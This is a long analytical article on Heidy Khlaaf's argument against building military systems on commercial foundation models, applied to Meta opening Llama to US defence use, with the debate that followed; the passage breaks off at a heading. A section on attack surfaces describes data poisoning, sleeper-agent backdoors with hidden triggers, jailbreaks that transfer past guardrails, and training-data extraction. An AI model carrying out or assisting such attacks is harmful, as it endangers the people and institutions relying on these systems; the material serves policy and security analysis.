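# Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of Meta opening Llama to US military use

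## Meta's decision of November 2024 and how Khlaaf's warning entered the debate

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, released the models for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids military use. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies working on defence and national security, and for their contractors.

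A month earlier, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, had published a paper with two co-authors. In it, they warned against building military systems on commercial AI models. At least one news report on Meta's decision cited the paper. The criticism of the Llama decision attributed to Khlaaf is therefore a general argument that someone else applied to Llama.

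### Llama and its licence

When Meta releases a Llama model, it publishes the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and offline, as the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* newsletter explains. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material such as military documents. Meta has no access to what users put into a downloaded model or get out of it, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. By August 2024 users had downloaded Llama more than 350 million times, Deccan Herald reported.

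Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of the term, disagrees. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objects that the licence denies people the freedom to use the model for any purpose, discriminates between users and excludes whole fields of activity. A service with more than 700 million users, for instance, has to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meyer (2024) pointed out in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta also keeps its training data secret, which rules Llama out under the newer definitions written for AI. "Open-weight" is the more accurate label. In its own FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by referring to a "bespoke commercial license".

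That licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bars people from using the model to help plan or develop activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first entry under that heading begins "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and also covers anything subject to the US State Department's arms export rules. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause.

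The wording leaves some room for argument. Repairing a transport plane is military work, but it does not obviously risk anyone's death. Meta has applied other parts of the list to particular tasks rather than to everything a user does. For example, the policy also bans the operation of critical infrastructure, but according to the FAQ, a company that runs such infrastructure may still use Llama for unrelated work. Meta interpreted the military clause more strictly, at least towards China.

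### Five weeks in autumn 2024

In October 2024, Khlaaf published *Mind the Gap* with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker, who works at Signal, the encrypted messaging service. They argued that commercial foundation models (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) carry personal data and security weaknesses that make them dangerous in military intelligence and targeting.

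On 1 November Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had been building on Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an early and fairly small version, to answer questions on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT and hoped to extend it from intelligence analysis to strategic planning and command decisions.

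It is hard to say how good ChatBIT was. Its makers wrote that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured capability or whether anyone had put the tool into service. They had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most such models. Reuters also found a paper from a Chinese state aviation company on using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another paper on using Llama in police work.

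Meta responded with a legal argument and a strategic one. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that "Any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized" and violates the company's acceptable use policy. In a longer statement printed by Gizmodo, a spokesperson called one outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. Nover reports in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta said it had taken unspecified action against the developers. It is difficult to see what that could have achieved, because Meta cannot recall a copy of the weights once someone has it, and Pomfret and Pang noted that the company has few ways of enforcing its terms.

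The story became part of an existing debate in Congress about export controls. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited it as a reason to keep American AI out of Chinese hands.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made the announcement three days after the Reuters report. Meyer thought it unlikely that Meta was doing damage control, since nobody assembles that many corporate partnerships in a couple of days. Other evidence supports Meyer. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on 4 November that its engineers had incorporated Llama into a tool for searching large document collections. The week before, Mark Zuckerberg had mentioned work on adopting Llama across the US government on a call with investors, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

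The ChatBIT story may still have affected how Meta presented the decision. According to a story carried by Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that executives feared harsh regulation of open models and that the Reuters report had increased this fear. In his post, Clegg argues at length that American open models must prevail over Chinese ones.

### What Clegg announced, and what changed

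The post *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names fourteen companies that would bring Llama to government agencies. They are the consultancies Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte; the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake; the defence contractors Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin and Palantir; and Scale AI, which supplies training data and customised models.

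The uses Clegg described varied widely in how close they came to combat. Oracle was building a system on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on secure clouds, and IBM offered them to national security agencies in data centres the agencies run themselves. Scale AI, by contrast, was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", work that became Defense Llama, a chat tool for government users. He also said language models in general could help with logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing.

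Clegg did not mention the ban on military use in the post. Deccan Herald's report described the move as an exception to the acceptable use policy, which seems right, because Meta did not change the policy's text. The military clause is still in the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website. It is also in ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the policy for Llama 4, which came out five months after the announcement. ScanCode LicenseDB is a catalogue of software licences. According to Meta's FAQ, government agencies and their partners who want to do something the policy prohibits can write to the company, which decides case by case.

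In November 2024, Meta gave US agencies and their suppliers legal permission to use Llama for military work. The weights were already public, and any US agency could have downloaded them earlier, as the Chinese researchers had done. Permission matters a good deal to a company like Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers and shareholders, and a business relationship with Meta to protect, but hardly at all to a military laboratory in Beijing. If Meta read the clause as broadly for American users as Montgomery read it for the PLA, even Oracle's maintenance project would have needed clearance for work on military aircraft.

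The exception also brought Meta into line with its competitors. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses earlier in 2024. Hays (2024) found in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that several branches of the Defense Department were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, though most of this work was still small.

### How Khlaaf's paper came to be about Llama

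Khlaaf's background is in systems safety engineering. Engineers in this field try to establish whether a machine whose failure could kill people is fit for its job. They make a narrow claim about the system that evidence could refute, then test the system against it. Khlaaf and colleagues complain in their paper that discussions of military AI have neglected this approach. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was working out how to assess the risks of its coding tool Codex.

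Press coverage linked AI Now's research to Meta's decision. The AI Now Institute's *Meta says it’s making its Llama models available* (2024), an entry on its website dated 24 December, reproduces a paragraph from a news story about the decision, under what appears to be TechCrunch's headline. The paragraph cites "a recent study" from AI Now and reports that military AI relies on personal data that adversaries could extract and use as a weapon, and that the models' biases and fabrications cannot currently be fixed. It says the study recommends building AI that is separate from commercial models.

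That news summary is a little firmer than the original. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems from commercial models, and they wanted policymakers to assess whether purpose-built military models are feasible and would be more accurate. They also warned that such models would keep some of the same faults. Someone who read only the news version could conclude that the Pentagon just needs to train its own model.

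Khlaaf does not appear to have discussed Llama by name in any interview or article. When The Intercept (2024) examined Defense Llama three weeks after Clegg's post, the experts it quoted were munitions specialists and a legal scholar. Khlaaf's later public comments on language models in targeting, such as a statement on AI Now's site, concern Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the US military. The main text of *Mind the Gap* does not mention Llama either. Its examples of foundation models are OpenAI's ChatGPT and its image generator Dall-E.

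It is still reasonable to apply the paper to Llama, which is a commercial foundation model as the paper uses the term. The paper's concern about attacks explicitly covers models that are "open or closed source". It also describes companies fine-tuning commercial models on military data, as Scale AI later did with Llama, and mentions Scale AI's pitch of an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. But the paper was written before Meta made its offer, so it could not consider the offer's terms, under which an agency can keep the model and its own data on machines it controls.

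### After the decision

Meta soon widened the exception. A spokesperson said in November 2024 that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would also have access. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, according to *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company might add more countries in consultation with the US government.

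The offer to Europe contrasts oddly with the ordinary licence, which withholds the newer multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) from companies and individuals based in the EU. Kaplan did not say whether European defence contractors would get those models.

By then soldiers were using Llama. Kaplan described a pilot project with the US Army to speed up routine repairs. Meta also publicised SOFChat, a platform for US special operations forces that includes Llama, and said it lets them write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. The company gave no figures for how often the reports were correct, a question Khlaaf's argument raises.

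The Llama line seems to have ended. Llama 4, from April 2025, is still the newest version on Meta's developer site, and the company has moved to a family named Muse. It launched the first Muse model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept it proprietary (Fortune, 2026). Meta still has ties to military AI. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI when it built Defense Llama, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In May 2026, Scale AI, which Meta backs, won a $500 million Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

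On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0. This is a standard open source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama" but added that Meta had again released only the weights, according to Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026).

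The effect on military users is not yet clear. The *Meta AI* page of Baseten, a company that hosts models, mentions a usage policy on top of the Apache licence, and such a policy could keep the old ban. If it does not, any army, including the PLA as well as the Pentagon's forces, can build on Muse Glimmer without asking Meta.

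## Khlaaf's argument against commercial foundation models in military systems

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues base their case mainly on national security. They argue that an army that builds on commercial foundation models gives its enemies new ways to attack it, and that the personal data in those models can help enemies find and follow the country's citizens. Nobody can fully trace where the models' data came from or who worked on it, so nobody can give the assurances that military engineers normally require.

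### CBRN weapons and the AI already in use

In October 2024, much of the policy debate about dangerous AI concerned the fear that a capable enough model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A US executive order of October 2023 had therefore required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Another proposal was to restrict the release of model weights.

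Khlaaf and colleagues call the CBRN danger hypothetical and object that these measures don't address how armies already use AI. Almost no existing model reached the reporting threshold, so a company could supply the military without reporting anything. Developers had also matched the performance of large models with much less computing power, so the operation count is a poor measure of what a model can do. Armies were using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the work of finding and tracking targets, where a mistake can kill a civilian.

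The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. All three depend on personal data. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Khlaaf said Israeli targeting used information from WhatsApp and Google Photos, and objected that being in a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member should not be a death sentence. The article also cites a report by the magazine +972 that put Lavender's error rate near 10%.

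The authors acknowledge that none of these systems is a foundation model, though Defense One describes two of them that way. Lavender's error rate therefore doesn't show how often a language model such as Llama would be wrong. The Israeli systems are relevant as a precedent, because an army acted on error-prone predictions from personal data and many civilians died.

To extend this argument to foundation models, the paper relied largely on sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that images from Dall-E could help Pentagon computers make sense of a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that would write targeting reports from publicly available information. Six months later, Khlaaf and West (2025) gave a stronger example in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They cite reporting that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate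 intercepted communications, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. Errors in those transcripts and translations could pass into Lavender and the other systems.

### Personal data in the models

Commercial developers train their models on huge amounts of data from the web and data brokers, much of it about identifiable people. Khlaaf and colleagues describe several ways an outsider can extract information from a model. A membership attack determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion, or training data extraction, recovers some of the training data from the model's answers. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to train a second model that behaves like the original. All of these attacks can work through ordinary access to a model, without its weights.

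Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" individual records. The authors cite a study in which the unlearning itself allowed an attacker to reconstruct the record. They conclude that there is no reliable way to stop personal data in current foundation models from contributing to ISTAR.

An adversary could also use a model to draw conclusions about people. The paper's example is a 2024 project that connected Meta's smart glasses to a face recognition service. The service found web pages about a stranger, and a language model worked out the person's name, job and other details. This example does not quite support the paper's point, because the details came from the web pages and the method would presumably have worked with a model trained without personal data.

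Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine cannot build anything like Lavender because it lacks fine-grained surveillance data on Russia's population, which raises a similar difficulty. So targeting of this kind does depend on personal data, but it is less clear that the fragments of it in a chatbot would be much of a substitute for surveillance.

The policy that follows from this argument is mostly about privacy. A 2024 executive order restricted the transfer of Americans' bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", but it did not cover models trained on such data, and the authors want to close that gap. Keeping Llama out of the Pentagon would not protect this data, because the model's weights are already public. If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own records, an attacker might then extract military secrets from it.

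### New ways to attack a military system

A foundation model's behaviour depends on its training data, which an attacker can tamper with long before any army adopts the model. In data poisoning, someone plants harmful examples where developers will collect them, and the model later misbehaves. A model can also be a "sleeper agent" that behaves normally until a cue triggers a hidden behaviour. Ordinary tests may miss this because the testers do not know the cue.

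Other attacks come after training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions, and an adversarial input is designed to make it give a wrong answer. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which such attacks on one model also worked on another, and they infer that an enemy could bypass whatever fine-tuning or guardrails an army adds. The enemy can also practise on the commercial model underneath the military tool, since it is available to everyone.

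The people who help make a model are another weak point. Developers employ workers to label data and rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to adjust its behaviour. A hostile or careless rater could make the model worse, in general or on chosen subjects. Debates about human control of weapons usually concern the operator who approves a strike. Khlaaf and her co-authors extend the concern to workers who shaped the model much earlier, perhaps without knowing that a military would use it.

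Khlaaf raised this problem again in a March 2026 PBS interview, *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*. Khlaaf said that nobody vets the commercial supply chain as the military would vet its own, and mentioned Anthropic's finding that about 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

### Traceability

Engineers who build safety-critical systems document everything that goes into them, from design through to manufacture, a practice called traceability. With a full record, an investigator can establish that nobody compromised the system along the way, or find the point where somebody did. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models have no adequate record of their data or of the people who labelled it and rated the models' answers.

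This is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it does not depend on anyone having carried out an attack. If the rules require a history for every part, a part without one fails even if it is sound. An agency can download Llama's weights and test them for as long as it likes, for example, but it cannot find out what produced them without Meta's training data.

The Defense Department includes traceability in its ethical principles for AI, but Defense One notes that the principles are voluntary. West told the outlet that the government was already creating exceptions, such as a faster security approval process for generative AI. Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, shared the authors' doubts. She said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

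### The conclusion, and what it leaves open

Khlaaf and her colleagues conclude only that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models. Elsewhere in the paper, they add that it may be impossible to secure these models to the level a military needs, and that the added risks could outweigh any benefit. AI Now's web page about the paper uses "will be necessary" instead, which might explain the firmer wording in the press.

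They ask policymakers to give priority to five considerations:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk, with existing data-protection rules as a possible basis for action.
2. Require traceability for all military AI, along with established methods of secure development.
3. Assess whether developers can build military-only foundation models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect sensitive intelligence.
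4. Limit the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, and extend the limits to models trained on that data.
5. Protect human rights, for instance where a government could train a model on purchased data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

None of these is a ban on commercial models in the military, although a strict traceability rule could have nearly the same effect.

The authors also don't want companies to keep their models secret. They call the debate over publishing weights "futile", because the extraction attacks don't need the weights and work on closed models too. The paper therefore offers little support for stopping Meta from releasing Llama in response to the ChatBIT story. If the Pentagon replaced Llama with a closed model from OpenAI, it would still have the same problems and could no longer inspect the weights.

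"Futile" seems too strong, however. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the works the authors cite for it, is about copying only part of a model. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model in private, as the makers of ChatBIT did, but copying a closed model through its answers takes more work and gives the company a chance to notice.

The authors acknowledge that the proposed separation has limits. A military-only foundation model would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its outputs could still extract data from it. But the army would be able to trace the model's history, which would make poisoning easier to guard against. It is uncertain whether an army could gather enough data of its own to train a useful general model, which is presumably why the authors recommend an assessment before building one.

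By 2026 Khlaaf had more hope for narrower software, telling PBS that purpose-built military models are much more accurate in military settings than general commercial ones and citing "a lot of research". But in the same answer Khlaaf described an Air Force targeting model, apparently purpose-built, that was 25% accurate in practice although its users believed it was 90% accurate. A narrow model also cannot do some of the jobs that made Llama attractive to the Pentagon, such as answering questions about a large collection of documents.

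### Risk thresholds and the nuclear comparison

*Mind the Gap* does not specify how reliable a military model would have to be. Khlaaf and West took up that question in April 2025. They distinguish a society's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. An engineer can call a system safe only in relation to a threshold, and nobody with democratic authority has set one for AI.

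Khlaaf and West use nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped create formal risk analysis during the United States' arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life, and a design target far below that. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both, and that they use an arms race with China as the excuse.

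Khlaaf and West accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", which means using the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. In traditional practice, the target comes first and the safety case shows that the system meets it, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set targets. Khlaaf and West object to general benchmarks on similar grounds. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no test for vehicles in general. A high score on puzzles is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify a target.

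The paper lists the standard safety integrity levels, which show how reliable engineers expect a safety function to be. The lowest level allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the times someone needs it, and the highest at most once in 10,000. Khlaaf has said that generative models are often only about 50% accurate, which would put them well outside even the lowest level. The two figures measure different things, though, because a safety function such as an emergency shutdown either works or doesn't, while a language model can get a date wrong in an otherwise sound report.

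The nuclear comparison works well against the kind of argument Clegg made for Llama, that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China. The United States developed strict safety rules during a much more dangerous race, and Khlaaf and West think the rules made the country stronger. The comparison is less useful for setting a numerical limit, because Starr's limits protect the public from accidents at power stations, while an army sometimes intends to kill. Khlaaf and West do not propose a figure. They want public bodies to agree on one, which they concede could take decades, and they ask governments to keep existing military standards in the meantime.

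Khlaaf and West also refuse to use average human performance as the standard. Many defenders of military AI would disagree, because rejecting a model that makes fewer mistakes than tired analysts could lead to more deaths. Khlaaf and West reply that AI fails in unpredictable ways that differ from human failures, so a model and a person with similar average performance can pose very different dangers. This justifies looking beyond the average, but it seems a weak reason to ignore the comparison altogether.

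Errors can also build up when one system feeds another. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Khlaaf and West describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. A strike could then be based on both a bad target recommendation and a bad estimate of who would die. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), a visual project with the monitoring group Airwars, presents this chain to a general audience.

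According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued in a September 2026 *Nature* article that AI companies should face independent scrutiny and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do.

### From autonomous weapons to decision support

Khlaaf made her argument most directly in March 2026, early in the war on Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just refused to let the Pentagon use the company's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this. Anthropic was still willing to let the military use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

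Khlaaf thought this position incoherent. In a comment in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026), she argued that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision-support systems. These systems make recommendations and leave the decision to a person, but people tend to accept a computer's recommendations without checking them, a habit researchers call automation bias. If the person approves every recommendation, the model's mistakes have the same result as they would in an autonomous weapon, and the distinction between the two uses is "superficial" in practice.

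Much policy depends on that distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems that generate target recommendations. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) shares Khlaaf's concern and argues that company "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and draw attention away from the targeting tools the same companies are helping to build.

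Khlaaf's inference holds only if human reviewers catch very few errors. Amodei can consistently say that a model is too unreliable to act alone but good enough to advise a person who checks its work. One of Khlaaf's examples favours Amodei's position. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described a language model that mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload". The mistake put people on a target list, but Khlaaf added that someone had caught it.

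Khlaaf argues that reviewers will not have time to check the software's recommendations. Khlaaf told PBS that the US military hopes to select a thousand targets an hour with its Maven system, and that it says a team of 20 can replace 2,000 people. If those 20 people reviewed a thousand targets in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. It is hard to imagine anyone checking targets carefully at that speed, particularly when the software does not make clear how it reached a recommendation.

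Khlaaf's argument concerns targeting, and she accepts that a model's mistake in an email is harmless. Many of the uses Meta announced for Llama fall between these two in risk. Oracle's maintenance tool, for example, is not used to choose targets, but a technician who trusts a wrong diagnosis could clear an unsafe aircraft to fly.

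## The case for military use of Llama, and critics who object on other grounds

Neither Meta, the Pentagon, nor any contractor appears to have replied to Khlaaf or to *Mind the Gap*, and Defense One's article on the paper includes no response from any of them. When The Intercept later asked about criticism of Defense Llama, Meta declined to comment and only Scale AI defended the product. The people who argued for military use of Llama were mostly answering others, such as legislators who wanted to restrict open models.

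Among scholars, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They argue that critics of "military AI" lump together systems with little in common, and that an objection to one system often fails against another. Software that nominates targets carries different risks from software that helps mechanics or handles paperwork. It also matters whether the software informs a person, recommends an action or carries one out.

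By this reasoning, Lavender's errors are not an argument against Oracle's maintenance tool. Khlaaf could accept much of this, since safety engineers also judge a system in the particular job it does. But the reasoning works less well against her worries about the supply chain, because if someone poisoned Llama's training data, every tool built on Llama could inherit the problem, whatever its job.

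### Clegg's reasons

Clegg hopes language models can help with logistics, cyber defence and tracking terrorist financing because they can process vast amounts of data and draw usable conclusions from it. In much of this work a person could check the result before anyone acted on it, so mistakes should usually do less harm than in targeting. Clegg gives no evidence of how well Llama performs any of these tasks.

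Clegg also points out that the US military has relied on open source software for decades, and he credits it with speeding up defence research, exposing security flaws and helping incompatible systems communicate.

Clegg's largest claim is that one open standard for AI will emerge worldwide, as happened with Linux, the free operating system, and with Android on phones. He expects it to become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance whether or not the United States takes part, so he wants it to be American. Meyer reads this as a bid to make Meta's version of open source the accepted one. Clegg also wants the standard to be based on openness and transparency, although Meta keeps its training data secret.

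On the danger of misuse, Clegg says countries are responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully. He points to a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many allies have endorsed. Khlaaf's co-author West had already told Defense One that voluntary frameworks are insufficient where lives are at stake.

### A model the army can keep

The engineering case for Llama is stronger than Clegg's post suggests. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* makes that case most fully. Masao Dahlgren, then a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, probably finished the brief in August or September 2024. It draws on a roundtable held on 1 August and treats SB 1047, a California bill that could have limited open models, as still pending. Nover notes that the governor had vetoed the bill by the time of the ChatBIT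 story. The brief therefore seems to predate both Khlaaf's paper and Meta's decision.

Dahlgren's first practical point is that an agency can run an open-weight model on its own isolated network, so its questions and documents stay there. The agency may also have to certify only the contractor who built the application, and not the model's developer. One example is Lockheed Martin's document tool, LMText Navigator, which in November 2024 ran "securely and on premises" and was used by more than 40,000 of the company's employees. Scale AI restricted Defense Llama to controlled government environments, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

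The model can also run where there is no network. Meta describes a Llama-based model from EdgeRunner AI that runs on an ordinary laptop. Soldiers can use it to translate, work out how much food and water they need, or find a safe place to land an aircraft.

Running Llama on an isolated network addresses part of Khlaaf's argument. Several of the attacks she describes work by sending a model many questions, which an outsider can't do if the network is isolated. This gives some protection to any secrets the model has learned from military data, but it doesn't remove faults that were already in the weights when the agency downloaded them. If the model runs on a laptop in the field, an enemy who captures the laptop may also get the fine-tuned weights.

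Dahlgren's second argument is that open models make the Pentagon less dependent on a single supplier, and he compares AI models with helicopters. When the Army chose a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for open design. The winner gave full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. AI models also need maintenance, such as retraining when conditions change. If the Pentagon has a model's weights, it can ask several contractors to compete for that work, whereas the developer of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to a rival.

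The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans tested this argument in March 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that the department designated the company a supply chain risk and ended the government's contracts with it. The government lost access to a model because of a disagreement over permitted uses, which supports Dahlgren. But OpenAI stepped in within hours, which suggests that competition between closed suppliers can also limit dependence.

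Meta could not withdraw a downloaded copy of Llama in such a dispute, and it may not have wanted to. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to comply with the department's policy on use. The Pentagon benefits from a model that nobody can take away, but anyone who hopes that developers will refuse dangerous uses loses a safeguard.

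Dahlgren calls his evidence "preliminary" and asks the Pentagon to compare open and closed models on real tasks. He acknowledges that fabricated answers are a serious obstacle to military use, and hopes that researchers with access to the weights will reduce them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, supported the brief, and AI and defence companies took part in the roundtables.

### Is Llama like Linux?

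Much of the case for openness depends on a comparison with Linux. Dahlgren says that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run on systems derived from Linux. Decrypt LOL's *Meta's Llama Model Used in Military Applications and Policy Shift* (2024) reports that Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also compares Llama with Linux and argues that open models promote transparency.

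The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, welcomed Meta's exception for US forces but calls the comparison misleading. It argues that Linux became secure because anyone who found a flaw in the code could propose a fix, and people did so for many years, whereas a language model consists of "giant arrays of inscrutable numbers" that soon become outdated. It adds that outsiders would also need the training data to audit a model for backdoors.

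That is close to Khlaaf's argument about traceability, though it comes from a supporter of the decision. The weights are still useful to an inspector because, as Dahlgren says, engineers can use them to investigate why a model failed.

Brooks offered another answer, telling the magazine IEEE Spectrum that safety depends on layers of mitigation. This approach does not require anyone to understand the model completely, and no single safeguard has to be perfect if the next one catches what it misses. An army could restrict the tasks it gives a model, test it on those tasks and have people check the results. Brooks also took Meta's change of policy as a sign that the guardrails around models are fluid.

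Khlaaf disputes whether the layers work. In a news story reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she says that having a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". In comments to DefenseScoop, also on the institute's site, she criticised the Pentagon for halving the office that oversees operational testing. Brooks's principle is sound, but it supports military use of Llama only where someone has shown that the other safeguards are good enough.

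### The competition with China, two years on

The Foundation for American Innovation described Meta's exception as "Better late than never". It complained that US forces were getting permission at least five months after the Chinese military had a Llama-based model "deployed", although Reuters had not established that anyone was using ChatBIT in service. The complaint is fair, since the licence had restrained only those who obeyed it, but it doesn't address reliability. If Khlaaf is right, the Chinese researchers were mistaken to use Llama, and their use of it gave the Pentagon no reason to do the same.

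ChatBIT itself did not alarm the Foundation, because DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already rivalled a mid-sized Llama 3 on most tests. The Foundation expected US chip export controls to widen the American lead in the following years.

This has not happened in at least one important field. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer found it about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

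Their main concern is commercial. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen say the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. They draw a comparison with Huawei, whose equipment American phone networks bought for similar reasons. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models later would also take years and cost billions.

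So Clegg was right that open models would spread through the economy and that Chinese ones might win. American politicians and companies have largely taken up his cause. The chairmen want the United States to build its own alternative, and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Palantir signed a letter with the same aim, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

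This does little to strengthen the case for military use of Llama. Companies chose Chinese models for their price and performance, and two years of Llama use at the Pentagon did not stop them. An American open standard could also succeed commercially without being used for targeting.

The chairmen's reasons for distrusting Chinese models support Khlaaf's case. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes in the influence of the people who trained it, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how it behaves. Hosting the model in the United States does not reassure them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report as saying that Airbnb runs its customised Chinese models on US infrastructure. An American developer is much less likely to build in hidden behaviour for Beijing, but it still collects training data from the public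 web, where Beijing or anyone else can plant documents.

Khlaaf and West are sceptical of arms-race arguments in general. They point out that AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, can't give tangible proof of what they do. This seems less true of cyberattacks, where a working attack tool is fairly tangible proof. But the point is still a good objection to claims about which country's models would be better at planning a battle.

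### Harris: free release arms adversaries

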